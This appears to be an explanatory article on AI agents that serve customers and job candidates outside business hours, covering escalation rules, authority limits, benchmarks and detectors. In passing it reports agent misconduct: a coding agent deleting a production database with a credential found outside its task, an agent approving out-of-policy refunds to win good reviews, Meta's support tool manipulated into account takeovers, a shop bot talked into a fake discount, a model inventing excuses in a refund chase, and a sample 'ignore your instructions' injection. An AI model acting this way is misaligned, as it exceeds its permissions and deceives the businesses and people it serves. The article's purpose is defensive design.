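# AI agents that deal with customers and job candidates outside business hours: escalation, human review and accountability

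## AI agents at work when the office is closed

An AI agent in customer service or recruitment is a program that uses a large language model to converse with people by text or voice. It can also act for a company, for example by issuing a refund or scoring a job interview. Running an agent costs about as much at 3 a.m. as at noon, so many companies leave theirs on overnight, at weekends and on public holidays. Some companies also keep employees on a late shift. At the others, the agent works through unstaffed hours, when no employee is on duty to take over its conversations.

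When the office is closed, colleagues aren't there to step in if a conversation goes wrong, so the company must decide in advance what the agent may do alone, which signs mean that a case needs a person, and what the customer or candidate gets until that person arrives. Someone must also check the agent's work afterwards and answer for its mistakes. That responsibility usually falls on both the deployer, which uses the agent with its own customers or candidates, and the vendor, which supplies the agent or the platform it runs on.

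### The parts of an agent

OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, written for teams making their first agent, lists a model, tools and instructions as an agent's three components. An agent that serves customers also needs a knowledge base and an escalation rule.

The model reads the conversation and generates the next reply or action. The instructions set out how it should behave, and OpenAI advises companies to draw them from their existing operating procedures and support scripts. The knowledge base holds facts the model could not otherwise know, such as a shop's returns policy or an employer's shift pattern. Software searches it for entries relevant to the question and adds them to the text the model reads. In *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), a paper on customer-service agents, the top search result was the correct help entry for only about 57% of questions. The figure rose to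 about 81% when a language model chose the entry after reading the candidates and evidence from the company's own rules.

Tools connect the model to the company's systems. Data tools look things up, such as an order or a candidate's application, while action tools make changes, such as updating a record, sending a message or paying out money. TechTarget's *Autonomous service still needs a human handoff* describes a company, Furnished Finder, that is moving from an assistant that answers questions to one that can look inside an account and then to one that can alter a rental listing's calendar. The difference matters most when no staff are working. An agent that can only answer questions may misinform a customer overnight, but one with action tools can also cancel the wrong order and repeat the mistake with the next customer before anyone comes to work.

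Escalation is the decision that a case needs a person, and handoff is the transfer of the case to that person with the information needed to continue it. A company can leave the decision to the model, set a fixed rule, or combine the two. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* combines them by using signals from the conversation to flag a possible handoff, which ordinary program code then accepts or rejects. The code uses a running record of the agent's requests for clarification and the customer's requests for a person, which resets when the conversation moves to a different matter. An employee can read and test such a rule, and work out the next morning why a case was or wasn't handed off, which is much harder when the model alone decides. But such a rule could also keep a customer from reaching a person if they have asked plainly but only once.

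Voice agents have two further parts: speech recognition, which turns the speaker's words into text for the model, and a speech generator, which turns the model's text into sound. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) describes both in an agent that interviews job applicants.

### One request at 2 a.m.

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop at 2 a.m. to say that a £180 coffee machine arrived broken, and asks for a refund. The shop is invented, but the sequence follows the design that OpenAI recommends.

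Guardrails, which are automatic checks on what enters and leaves the agent, screen the message before or while the model processes it. They are meant to catch attacks such as OpenAI's example of a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000. The coffee machine complaint passes. The model calls a data tool, which returns the order and the delivery date. It then searches the knowledge base for the policy on damaged goods, finds that the shop wants a photograph, and asks the customer for one. Each result goes back into the model, which generates the next step. The loop ends when the model replies without calling another tool or when the loop reaches a preset number of turns.

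For refunds, the shop has set the agent's authority limit, the boundary between what it may do alone and what must wait for a person, at £100. If the machine had cost £60, the agent would have called the refund tool and settled the matter within minutes, without an employee. Because the machine cost £180, the escalation rule applies. OpenAI advises stopping for human review before actions that are sensitive, irreversible or costly, such as large refunds and order cancellations. It also advises escalation when an agent has failed several times to understand what the customer wants.

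During the day, an employee opens the chat, looks at the photograph and approves the payment. At 2 a.m., the agent can write a summary and file a ticket, but nobody may read it for seven hours. OpenAI's advice goes only as far as the transfer to a person and doesn't cover hours when nobody is there to take the case. What the customer is told next depends on what the shop arranged beforehand.

### Who can step in, and how soon

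The shop can choose from three arrangements. Under live takeover, an employee is on duty and can join the conversation while the customer is still in it. Strictly speaking, those hours are staffed, even if the employee is in another time zone. Under on-call cover, the system contacts an off-duty employee who has agreed to respond within a set time. Few shops would wake someone about an ordinary fault in a coffee machine, but they might if the machine had caught fire. Under next-working-day follow-up, the agent records the case and usually offers a callback, which is a promise that a person will be in touch later. A company can combine these arrangements, using on-call cover for emergencies and next-working-day follow-up for everything else.

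Many "human in the loop" safeguards assume that a person can take over a conversation while it is happening. A field experiment at the Chinese retailer Alibaba shows how much this assumption can matter. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 647 customer service workers on Alibaba's Taobao marketplace in August 2024. Some of them supervised an AI agent that handled standardised requests. A particular worker was responsible for each of the agent's chats and could watch it and take over, and monitoring software flagged chats that seemed to be failing.

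The agent handled 11,069 chats under this supervision. Alibaba had selected these chats as suitable for AI, yet people took over more than 65% of them. In 12.3% of all the chats, the worker noticed a problem and stepped in before the software had raised any flag. If the same system had run during unstaffed hours, nobody would have been there to finish roughly two thirds of its chats that night, or to catch the problems it had not flagged. Models have improved a great deal since August 2024, and a current agent would probably complete a larger share, but it would still have no worker watching for problems after hours.

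Recruitment firms often use "human in the loop" to mean that a person reviews what the agent said, did or recommended afterwards. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, which covered some 70,000 applications for customer service jobs in the Philippines, a human recruiter reviewed each interview afterwards and made the hiring decision, whether a person or an AI agent had asked the questions. This kind of review suits unstaffed hours well because nothing happens to the applicant until the recruiter has looked. But it can't help an applicant whose connection fails halfway through an interview at 1 a.m., or recover a refund that has gone to the wrong account. A deployer whose vendor promises a human in the loop therefore needs to know whether that person reviews the agent's action before or after it takes effect.

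### How much happens out of hours

Recruitment has the most figures, nearly all from companies that sell or use the agents. Adecco Group (2025), a large staffing company, reported in July 2025 that 57% of its UK agent's conversations with candidates took place outside standard working hours. The agent screens people by text message or email. At the start of each day, recruiters get a list of candidates ready for contact, so in practice they follow up on the next working day. In June 2026 Adecco (2026) put the share at 51% of 1.2 million interactions across ten countries. The later figure also covers other kinds of agent, including ones for onboarding and customer service, so the drop from 57% to 51% does not show a decline.

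Ribbon's software conducts a quarter of its job interviews between 10 p.m. and 2 a.m. local time, and more than 35% of those for manufacturing jobs, according to the vendor's *The 1am Job Interview Is Already Here* (2026). Those four hours are a sixth of the day, so candidates use them more than they would if interviews were spread evenly. Ribbon had given the data to the magazine WIRED, whose August 2026 report brought the practice wide attention. ThePrint's *1 am interviews are the latest trend in US job market* (2026), which retells that report, adds that the data came from over 500 client companies and that 15 to 20% of candidates interviewed by the hiring platform Greenhouse's voice agent choose a night slot. Another vendor, Alex, has published *48% of Interviews Happen After Hours*.

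These companies all benefit if people believe that demand at night is strong, and "outside working hours" can mean 6 p.m. as well as 3 a.m. The figures also don't show whether anyone was on duty at the time. Still, several firms with different products report shares well above a tenth, so the practice is probably not rare.

The evidence for customer service is thinner, and there seems to be no independent count. CallSphere, which sells voice agents, reports in *After-Hours Call Economics 2026* that 30 to 42% of calls to the small and medium-sized businesses on its system arrive outside nine to five on weekdays, with home services and healthcare at the high end. These figures cover only one vendor's clients, so they are weak evidence about banks or airlines.

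### Why companies do it, and the case against

Cost is the most obvious reason. Evenings, nights and weekends make up about three quarters of the week, so if CallSphere's range is roughly right, an hour when the office is open brings four to eight times as many calls as an hour when it is closed. An employee on the night shift would spend much of it waiting. Night workers are also hard to recruit and support. Wilkinson (2026), in *The 'Always On' Myth* in the trade publication CX Today, notes that overnight teams usually require new hires, who often work from home with little support.

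The other reason is access. Ribbon points to parents who have no quiet half hour until their children are asleep, factory and kitchen workers who cannot leave the floor for a recruiter's call, and people who would rather not be interviewed from their current workplace. Alex cites US government time-use data showing that 87% of full-time employees work on an average weekday, for 8.4 hours, against 29% on a weekend day. Some people can take a call at work, but hourly staff often cannot. Being interviewed by AI does not appear to hurt candidates' chances, since applicants in Jabarian and Henkel's experiment got job offers slightly more often after an AI interview.

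*1am Interviews Solve a Scheduling Problem, Not a Trust Problem*, by the recruitment training company SocialTalent, argues that a later time slot adds availability without making anyone accountable for the score. It cites Tim Millard, a candidate in the WIRED report, who recorded answers on camera at 9:30 p.m. and received an automated rejection two months later.

In customer service, the objection is that round-the-clock service without people is a worse service sold under the same name. Wilkinson reports a small test by Nerys Corfield, a director at the consultancy Injection Consulting, who phoned four major UK retailers at 8:15 p.m. during the Christmas peak. Two had live advisors available. Four calls by one consultant are too few to establish how common it is to have none, but 8:15 p.m. is not especially late. Wilkinson holds that a company claiming to be always on should give customers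 an equal experience at every hour. Customers seem to agree. In a survey published in August by Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, 87% said that companies using generative AI for customer service must provide access to a human agent. Some laws now give people a right to one.

Whether unstaffed service is worse depends on what it replaces. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI agent with no service at all, a comparison that favours the agent. In late 2023, a large online retailer randomly assigned about 44,600 shoppers with pre-purchase questions to either an AI agent or an automatic notice that customer service was unavailable. Sales were 16.3% higher with the agent. In a further comparison with the same notice, an agent that could escalate to a person raised sales by 25%. This larger gain gives some support to Wilkinson's side.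 The retailer was short of staff for such questions at any hour, so the experiment did not test night service specifically, and questions before a purchase are easier than complaints after one. But the notice closely resembles what many shops offer at 2 a.m.

An agent compares less favorably when it replaces an existing night shift, because the comparison is then with human staff. In the Alibaba experiment, customers whose chats the agent finished without help rated them 0.858 points lower, on a five-point scale, than customers with similar chats that people had handled. The agent's customers were no more likely to come back within a week about the same problem, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the agent's manner lowered the ratings. Employees were on duty throughout, so the experiment did not directly test unstaffed hours, but ratings would probably be no better when customers have no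 one to turn to.

Extra daytime work also offsets some of the saving on night wages. Wilkinson calls this the "morning hangover": the day team arrives to a backlog of customers whom the agent could not help and who have been annoyed since the previous evening. Returns on AI in customer service have been modest overall. Gartner (2026) reported in July that service and support leaders had put a median of 12% of their 2025 budgets into AI, more than leaders in any of the nine other business functions it assessed, but that only 24% could show positive financial returns. Gartner did not report results for night and day service separately.

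## Setting what the agent may do without staff

The shop with the broken coffee machine let its agent pay refunds of up to £100 without asking an employee. To set such a limit, or to rule out refunds entirely, a deployer has to consider whether anyone can undo the action, how much harm an error would do, and how much harm would come from waiting for an employee.

Actions are often harder to undo than they look. One message can correct a wrong delivery date, but money refunded to the wrong person may never come back, and an impostor who gets an account's email address changed can lock out its owner before morning. *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (Aquino, 2026) describes an extreme case from April 2026, when an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a platform for car rental companies, along with its backups. The founder was still restoring service thirty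 hours later. The agent was a coding agent doing a routine task and never spoke to customers, but it deleted the data using an access credential it had found in a file unrelated to the task. A company that wants a limit to hold overnight should build it into the tools and credentials the agent can reach, because a written instruction may not stop the agent.

For each action, a deployer can set the agent to do one of four things: act alone, act alone within a money limit, prepare the action for approval, or refuse. To prepare an action, the agent gathers the evidence and drafts a decision for an employee to approve or reject in the morning. Refusal suits requests that no employee should grant either. The table applies these settings to some common requests.

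| Request | Can someone undo it? | Cost of an error | Cost of waiting until morning | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a customer when an order will arrive | Yes, with a correction | Small | Small, but the answer is nearly free | Act |
| Move a candidate's interview | Usually | Small | The candidate may lose the slot | Act |
| Refund a damaged item | Sometimes | The sum paid | Annoyance, perhaps a lost customer | Act within a money limit |
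| Change the email address or bank details on an account | Often too late | Possibly everything in the account | Usually small | Prepare for approval |
| Reject a job candidate | Only if the candidate is still available | A lost job or a lost hire | Small | Prepare for approval |
| Reveal another customer's address | No | Possibly someone's safety | None | Refuse |

### Whether to act or wait

A short calculation helps with the cases in the middle. Let p be the chance that the agent gets the action wrong, L the loss if it does, and D the cost of delaying the action until an employee is available. Acting at once costs p × L on average, and waiting costs D, so the agent should act now if

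p × L < D.

If an $80 refund has a 3% chance of being wrong, and delaying it costs $4 in annoyance and lost business, the expected loss from paying it immediately is 0.03 × $80 = $2.40. This is less than $4, so the agent should pay. A change of account details might have only a 1% chance of error, but a mistake could cost $2,000. The expected loss is then $20 against the same $4 for delay, so the change should wait for staff, even though the agent is a third as likely to get it wrong.

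Dividing D by L gives the highest error rate that a deployer can accept, which is 5% for the refund and 0.2% for the account change. These ceilings also determine how much testing the agent needs. An agent with a true error rate of 5% would have about a one in twenty chance of getting 60 refunds right in a row, so 60 checked refunds without an error are decent evidence that the rate is below 5%. By the same standard, the account change needs about 1,500 correct results in a row, and a small company may not handle that many account changes in a year.

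The cost of delay depends partly on when a request arrives, so a single figure won't fit every case. A refund requested at 8 a.m. on a Tuesday may wait an hour, but one requested on a Friday evening may wait until Monday. Delay can also be riskier than acting. If a customer reports a stolen bank card at midnight, the agent should probably freeze it. Even if one such report in ten is mistaken and a needless freeze costs the customer $30 in inconvenience, the expected loss is $3 per report, while a thief could spend hundreds of dollars by morning. Unfreezing the card needs a separate, stricter setting.

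L should include what the customer loses as well as what the company pays, because otherwise the calculation will favour actions whose errors harm people outside the company. The rule also assumes that an employee would catch the error in the morning. If a hurried reviewer catches only half of the errors, holding the refund saves $1.20 instead of $2.40, which strengthens the case for paying at once. The account change should still wait, because holding it for that reviewer would still save $10.

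### Faults that repeat until morning

An agent's errors often share a cause, but the calculation treats each refund as independent. If someone editing the shop's returns policy at closing time accidentally deletes the line that requires a photograph of the damage, the agent may approve claims that it would have questioned an hour earlier. Six wrong refunds an hour, at $80 each, would cost the shop $480 if an employee noticed after one hour and $5,760 if nobody noticed for twelve. At its usual error rate of 3%, the agent would have to pay 200 refunds an hour to get six wrong.

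Știrile ProTV's *Riscurile tăcute ale inteligenței artificiale*, a Romanian news report that relays one by the US broadcaster CNBC, gives two examples of errors that build up in this way. A drinks maker's AI system mistook new holiday labels for a fault and kept ordering more production, leaving the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus cans. IBM found a customer service agent that had begun to approve refunds outside company policy after such refunds brought in good reviews. The report doesn't give the time of day of either error, but errors like these could grow much larger overnight.

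To see how this affects the authority limit, suppose the shop receives six genuine requests for an $80 refund during a twelve-hour night. Leaving them until morning costs 6 × $4 = $24. If the agent pays them, ordinary errors cost 6 × $2.40 = $14.40 on average, so paying looks cheaper. Suppose also that a fault begins at closing time on one night in a hundred. If someone notices it within an hour, it adds $4.80 to the average nightly cost, for a total of $19.20, and paying is still cheaper. If it runs for all twelve hours, it adds $57.60, for a total of $72, which is three times the cost of waiting.

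The same figures can be used to set a refund limit, assuming that every refund, right or wrong, is for the maximum amount. Without faults, letting the agent refund up to $133 would be worthwhile. The limit falls to $100 if an employee would catch a fault within an hour, and to about $27 if nobody would catch it for twelve hours. The agent itself is just as accurate at night, but its faults last longer. An error rate measured during the day is therefore too low for the night, since it includes only faults that employees cut short.

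Because a $27 limit on each refund would leave most of the shop's customers waiting, the shop could instead cap the total the agent may pay in one night. Refunds usually come to $480 a night, so a cap of $720 leaves room for a busy evening. A fault can then cost no more than $720, or an average of $7.20 a night, which brings the total cost down to $21.60. Paying the $80 refunds is again cheaper than waiting, and the limit for a single refund can rise to about $93. When the agent reaches the cap, it should keep preparing refunds for approval, so that an honest customer who comes late on a busy night loses only the $4 of delay.

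The figure of one faulty night in a hundred is invented, and few deployers know their own rate. At one in a thousand, the limit without a cap would be $95 instead of $27. This is another reason to have a cap, which holds the loss to $720 however wrong the guess is. The cap has to cover everything of value that the agent can give away, including store credit, discount codes and replacement goods, and ordinary program code should do the counting. For account changes, the shop can cap the number per night. An alarm that stops a faulty agent may act sooner, but the cap works even if the alarm misses the fault.

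### How often agents break company policy

Researchers estimate how reliably agents follow policy by having them serve simulated customers. The best-known tests are in the tau-bench family, developed by Sierra, a customer service software company. According to *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), each task includes a customer with a history and a goal, a database of orders or bookings, and policy rules. A second language model plays the customer. In some tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request. *PolicyGuide* (2026), a paper on keeping agents within policy, explains that an agent succeeds only if it leaves the database in the correct state and meets the task's requirements for what it tells the customer.

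A single success is weak evidence of how an agent will perform over a whole night, so these tests also report a stricter measure called pass^k. As defined in *Learning on the Job* (2026), a study that uses the banking tasks, pass^k counts a task only if the agent solves it in all of k independent attempts. An agent that succeeds 95% of the time on every task would get through eight attempts without a failure only about 66% of the time (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66).

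On the family's older tasks, strong models now do well at the first attempt. *Salesforce Koa* (2026), which compares the software company Salesforce's own model with others, reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 95.8% of telecom tasks, 81.6% of retail tasks and 62.5% of airline tasks. Small differences in set-up can change these scores considerably. OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, listed the older GPT-5.1 at 80.0% on the airline tasks on its *τ²-Bench* page in November 2026. Flaws in the benchmark also cause some of the failures. *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the tests to Japanese, reports that some tasks are impossible or have no single correct answer, and that the method of combining scores inflates some models' results.

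The newer banking tasks are closer to the work of a large company, whose rules are spread over many documents. In Sierra's *𝜏-knowledge*, the agent must search 698 documents, and a typical task needs information from about 19 of them. When Sierra released the test in March 2026, the best model solved 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt and 9.3% in all four attempts. GPT-5.5 later raised these figures to 37.4% and 20.6%. By the start of December, the best first-attempt score in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the banking tasks, was 51.3%, by Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max. That is double the March score, but the model still fails nearly half the tasks. Even when Sierra gave the best models at the March release the relevant documents, they solved only about 40% of tasks, so finding the right document is only part of the difficulty. Many models also took the correct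 action and then one the customer had not requested, such as filing a fraud dispute alongside a card replacement. This is a good reason to give an agent only the tools its job needs.

GPT-5.5 solved 20.6% of the banking tasks four times out of four. If its failures had been spread randomly across tasks, that figure would have been only about 2%, so it must solve some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. An overall success rate doesn't show this difference, but a deployer can find it by testing each kind of request many times, then let the agent act alone only on the kinds it consistently gets right.

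Phone calls are harder for AI agents than text. *EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios from airline customer service, healthcare human resources and IT support, with five attempts at each. To pass on accuracy, a system had to make exactly the right changes to the database, stay faithful to policy and the information it had, and speak names, codes and sums correctly. The best system passed 50% of attempts. The most consistent one, OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5, had an estimated 28% chance of passing all five attempts at a scenario. It left the database in the correct state in 74% of attempts but scored 0.36 out of 1 for faithfulness, so it often completed the task while misstating a fee or skipping a required confirmation. A company that checks only whether the right refund went out would miss such errors. When the caller had a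 French accent and there was café noise on the line, the task completion rate of systems that first turn speech into text fell by an average of 19 percentage points.

Voice agents are improving quickly. In Sierra's *𝜏-voice*, the best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for text agents. The strongest models of late 2026 are newer than any that Bogavelli and colleagues tested.

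None of these failure rates can be used as p in the act-or-wait rule. They include cases where the agent fails to pay a refund it should have paid, which causes a delay (costing D) rather than a wrong payment (costing L). The simulated tasks are also harder than most requests a shop gets at night. The benchmarks are more useful for comparing models and finding weaknesses, so a deployer still has to measure p on its own requests.

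A separate checker can lower p by comparing each proposed action with the policy before it takes effect. Many companies use another large language model for this, but Mazza and Levi (*SCOPE*, 2026) found that reasoning models changed a substantial share of their verdicts when they judged the same cases again. Their alternative turns the written policy into a program. Small models answer narrow questions, such as whether the customer has already asked for a person, and ordinary code combines the answers into a verdict. The program's verdicts barely changed across runs, and its accuracy was comparable to that of much more expensive models. Mazza and Levi work at Plurai, which developed the method. To enforce a plain money limit, a deployer needs only a line of code that compares two numbers.

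### Customers who manipulate the agent

The error rates above come mostly from simulated customers with ordinary requests, but some real customers deliberately try to make the agent break its rules.

The largest documented case of 2026 involved account changes. Outsiders used Meta's AI-assisted support tool to take over other people's Instagram accounts. The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected by the breach, which began on 17 April and which Meta discovered on 31 May. Meta's count may include some legitimate account recoveries. Meta wrote to Nebraska's attorney general that the tool worked as intended and that a bug in separate code had left out a check on the person making the request (*Incident Notification*, 2026). Meta disabled the tool on the day it identified the attack.

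The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* puts more of the blame on the design. The tool could make changes to an account that its users could not make directly, and the outlet argues that a step as hard to reverse as a password reset needs a fixed check that no conversation can get around. Both explanations point to the same remedy, which is to verify identity in code outside the language model. A nightly cap would probably have helped less, because the total averages about 460 accounts a day, which might not have stood out on a service of Instagram's size. Victims told reporters that they could not reach a person through the usual support channels. Owners waited days for a manual review, while the tool answered the attackers at once.

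An agent with limited tools can still make promises it cannot keep. Championat's *В Великобритании покупатель обманул чат-бота ИИ в магазине и получил скидку 80%*, a Russian news item, retells a British shop owner's account of an assistant that had answered questions without trouble for over six months. One customer then spent an hour persuading it to offer 80% off, with a discount code that did not exist in the shop's system, and placed an order worth £8,000. The owner cancelled the order, and the customer threatened to sue. Because the assistant could not create a working code, the owner had time to step in before losing any goods, though a shop may sometimes be liable for a false promise. A check on outgoing messages could block any discount not on the shop's list.

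The story rests on the owner's word, and anecdotes like it should be read with some caution. Viral posts in spring 2026 purported to show the customer service bots of McDonald's and Chipotle writing computer code for strangers. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports that an internal investigation at McDonald's found no evidence of this, and that Chipotle called the post about its bot a fake. The article adds that the underlying weakness is real, since users did get Amazon's shopping assistant to produce material far outside its purpose.

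It is also becoming easier for customers to persist, because they can now use AI assistants of their own. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports a simulation by the testing company Vals AI in which six assistants pursued a refund after the claim deadline had passed. Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, and Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why its user could not complete the bank's identity checks. Claude Opus 5.5 sent only eight messages in twelve weeks. Vals AI ran each model once, so the differences between them may be due to chance, but an AI assistant can keep trying while the office is closed.

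An agent that resists 99% of attempts has only a 37% chance of resisting a hundred in a row (pass^k with k = 100), if each attempt is independent. A shop can reduce the number of attempts by keeping one record per order, so that a refusal at midnight still applies when the customer rewords the request at 1 a.m., and by leaving the order for an employee after two or three refusals. It can also send refunds only to the card used for payment, which makes a successful attempt less valuable, and base the decision on its own delivery and payment records, which a customer cannot change in a chat.

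## Recognising when a conversation needs a person

Ordinary code can enforce an authority limit of £100, but software has to infer most other reasons for bringing in a person from what the customer writes or says. Companies commonly use five triggers, or conditions that cause an escalation: the customer asks for a person, raises a forbidden topic, asks something the agent will probably get wrong, fails repeatedly to get help, or becomes frustrated. Emergencies need to be detected separately because they cannot wait until morning.

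### Requests for a person

The simplest way to recognise that a customer needs a person is to provide a button for requesting one, but customers increasingly ignore it. *To escalate, or not to escalate, that is the question* (Yarullin, 2025) describes how the software company Intercom built the escalation system for its customer service agent, Fin. What customers type now triggers most of Fin's escalations. A small language model reads the conversation and estimates the probability of each of three options: escalate at once, offer a person, or let the agent carry on. For about a tenth of cases, mostly very long or complex ones, the system uses a large model instead.

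A detector like this can miss an oddly worded request, and a company can also block requests on purpose. Intercom's *Smarter handling of "don't escalate" routing rules* (2026) announced that Fin had become better at following instructions not to hand conversations over. Such an instruction may be sensible for a password reset, which an agent can do faster than a person. But it also makes the usual statistics harder to interpret. Intercom's *Optimizing Fin AI Agent for customer escalation and interaction* advises companies to monitor the share of conversations that reach a human team, which falls when fewer customers need a person but also when fewer of those who need one reach one.

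In the *Evidence-in-the-Loop* system, a model proposes handing the conversation to a person, and program code accepts or rejects the proposal. This can happen at two points in a turn. The model first classifies the message and rewrites it as a search query. If it also proposes a handoff and the code accepts, the turn can end without a search for an answer. Otherwise, the system gathers evidence, and a second model call chooses whether to answer, ask for clarification or hand off, within limits that the code enforces. Counters in the code also stop the agent from asking clarifying questions indefinitely.

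Whether the agent hands off a conversation then depends on where the company sets the counters. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* treats these thresholds as settings for each deployment and doesn't report separately how often the handoffs were right. During business hours, it can make sense to wait until a customer has asked twice, since each handoff takes an employee away from someone else. When the office is closed, a company could reasonably set the counter to one, because there is no employee to interrupt and recording a first request only adds a line to the morning's list.

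### Forbidden topics

Some companies want a person to deal with every legal threat or every complaint about an employee. The cheapest way to detect these topics is a blocklist of words. Mazza and Levi point out that blocklists cost almost nothing and always give the same result for the same message, but miss anything that doesn't literally match. A list containing "lawyer" and "sue" would not catch "my brother is a barrister and he'd love to see this chat".

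The alternative is to write the rule in plain language and use a model to determine whether it applies. About three quarters of Fin's traffic involved such rules by September 2025, according to Yarullin. Fin's model scores each rule separately and records which one caused an escalation, so employees can find bad rules later. Bad rules are easy to write. One of Intercom's own examples escalates the conversation if a customer asks about a refund, so an employee would also get every simple question about how long refunds take.

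A company can also list the topics that the agent may handle and escalate everything else. This catches subjects that nobody thought to forbid, but it also causes many more escalations. Alibaba's system worked roughly this way, and 44% of its agent's chats went to a worker because the customer's request had moved beyond what the agent could do.

### Low confidence

An agent can also escalate when it is likely to be wrong. By the act-or-wait rule, with q as the estimated chance that it is right, E as the cost of escalating and L as the loss from an error, it should do so if

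q < 1 − E/L.

For the $80 refund, the threshold is 95%.

The formula works only if q is accurate, and language models are poor at estimating it. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, gave eight models questions with known answers, such as whether a lender had approved an application or a guest had kept a hotel booking. Given a hint about how accurate such predictions usually are, each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, did so when it was about 91%. Neither size nor family predicted how cautious a model would be. Without the hint, the models overestimated their own accuracy in 66% of comparisons.

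Instructions helped when the models also had room to reason. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%, when it was told that an error was four times as bad as an escalation and was allowed to reason at greater length. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained another model, Qwen3.5-9B, on worked examples of the calculation. It was almost perfect when a hint supplied the accuracy, but without the hint its score fell to about 84% because it made up accuracy figures.

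The models are older than the best ones of late 2026, and none of the tasks was a customer conversation. Still, the results suggest that a deployer should estimate q from its own tests of each kind of request, rather than take it from the model. These tests will show which kinds of request the agent handles badly, but they won't identify the occasional confident mistake in a kind it usually handles well.

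### Repeated failure

Code can count repeated failures exactly, but only after the messages about the same problem have been identified. Mazza and Levi assembled 371 support dialogues in which the agent should escalate once a customer has raised the same unresolved matter three times, in any wording. A message that adds new information does not count. Models had to judge whether the agent had escalated exactly when it should. The small model GPT-5.4-nano was right 56% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 78% and GPT-5.5, with high reasoning effort, 89%. Using Mazza and Levi's method of turning a policy into a program, GPT-5.4-nano reached 82% and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash 91%.

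Escalating to a person after three failed attempts is late even if the system counts them perfectly, and a customer who gives up after two never reaches one. A counter that resets when the subject changes, like the one in *Evidence-in-the-Loop*, may also undercount failures when a customer alternates between asking about a missing parcel and its refund.

The agent's own behaviour is a simpler signal. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) proposes a monitor that hands over to a person when the agent calls the same tool with the same inputs about three times, or takes unusually long. Neither check requires interpreting language. The evidence that they help is thin. With the monitor, a prototype's success rate rose from 76% to 84% over roughly 500 runs, but the monitor made only three handoffs, far too few to explain the gain.

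### Frustration

Frustrated customers seldom swear. *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) studied 555 real conversations with an automated system that booked appointments and directed enquiries. The company's list of insults and angry words never flagged a calm conversation, but it found only 1% of the frustrated ones. GPT-4o found 96% when it was given the whole conversation, and 74% of the conversations it flagged were frustrated ones. It did much worse with only the customer's last message, because people showed frustration mainly through context and repetition. Many false alarms came from customers who had only turned down several appointment times. Three human annotators agreed only moderately about who was frustrated, so some of the errors reflect differences of judgement.

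Dissatisfaction that users keep to themselves is much harder to detect. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, 2026) used 824 messages from ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that disappointed them. Its score summarises precision across all levels of recall, and random guessing would get 17.8%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it read the user's message, and the best method scored about 33%. Some dissatisfied users gave little sign of it, such as one who had asked for an Instagram profile text and replied to the draft with only "shorter".

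Tone of voice could help, but a voice agent that converts speech to text loses it, and models that take in audio directly don't make much use of it yet. For *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) generated speech with neutral or frustrated wording in a neutral or frustrated voice. When the words were neutral and the voice mildly frustrated, all eight models they tested labelled the speaker frustrated in at most 3.1% of clips. Human listeners told the two voices apart in 65% of judgments, compared with 50% expected from guessing. Seven of the models recognised strong acted anger in at least 73% of clips, so a caller who shouts has a fair chance of triggering escalation, but one who is frustrated and stays polite has almost none.

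### A night with 400 conversations

Two measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of conversations needing a person that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged conversations that do need one. Suppose an agent handles 400 conversations in a night, 20 of which need a person, and its detector has 90% recall and 90% precision. The detector flags 20 conversations, 18 correctly and 2 as false alarms, and misses 2 that needed a person. A detector this good is possible, since *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports recall and precision above 90% for an agent that decides where to send distressed customers.

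Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is much less informative for a deployer. The detector above is 99% accurate, but one that never flagged anyone would still be 95% accurate. Yarullin reports accuracy above 98% for Fin's small model and gives neither recall nor precision. On this night, 98% accuracy would mean eight errors. Recall would be 100% if all eight were false alarms and 60% if all were missed cases.

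Most detectors produce a score, and the company chooses the threshold at which a conversation is flagged. The table shows how an invented detector might behave at different thresholds.

| Score needed for a flag | Flagged | Right | False alarms | Missed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 | 12 | 0 | 8 | 60% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2 | 90% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 50 | 19 | 31 | 1 | 95% | 38% |
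| 0 (flag everything) | 400 | 20 | 380 | 0 | 100% | 5% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 finds one more customer who needs a person and adds 29 false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on what a flag does. If it only puts the conversation on a list for the morning, and an employee needs two minutes to dismiss each false alarm, finding the extra customer takes about an hour of work. If the agent also ends the conversation and promises a callback, 29 customers lose help it could have given them at once. If a flag wakes an on-call employee, the threshold should be much higher. *Time to Transfer* (2020), an early study of when a chatbot should hand over, argued that a slightly early handoff should not count as a complete mistake. That holds at night too, if the agent keeps helping in the meantime.

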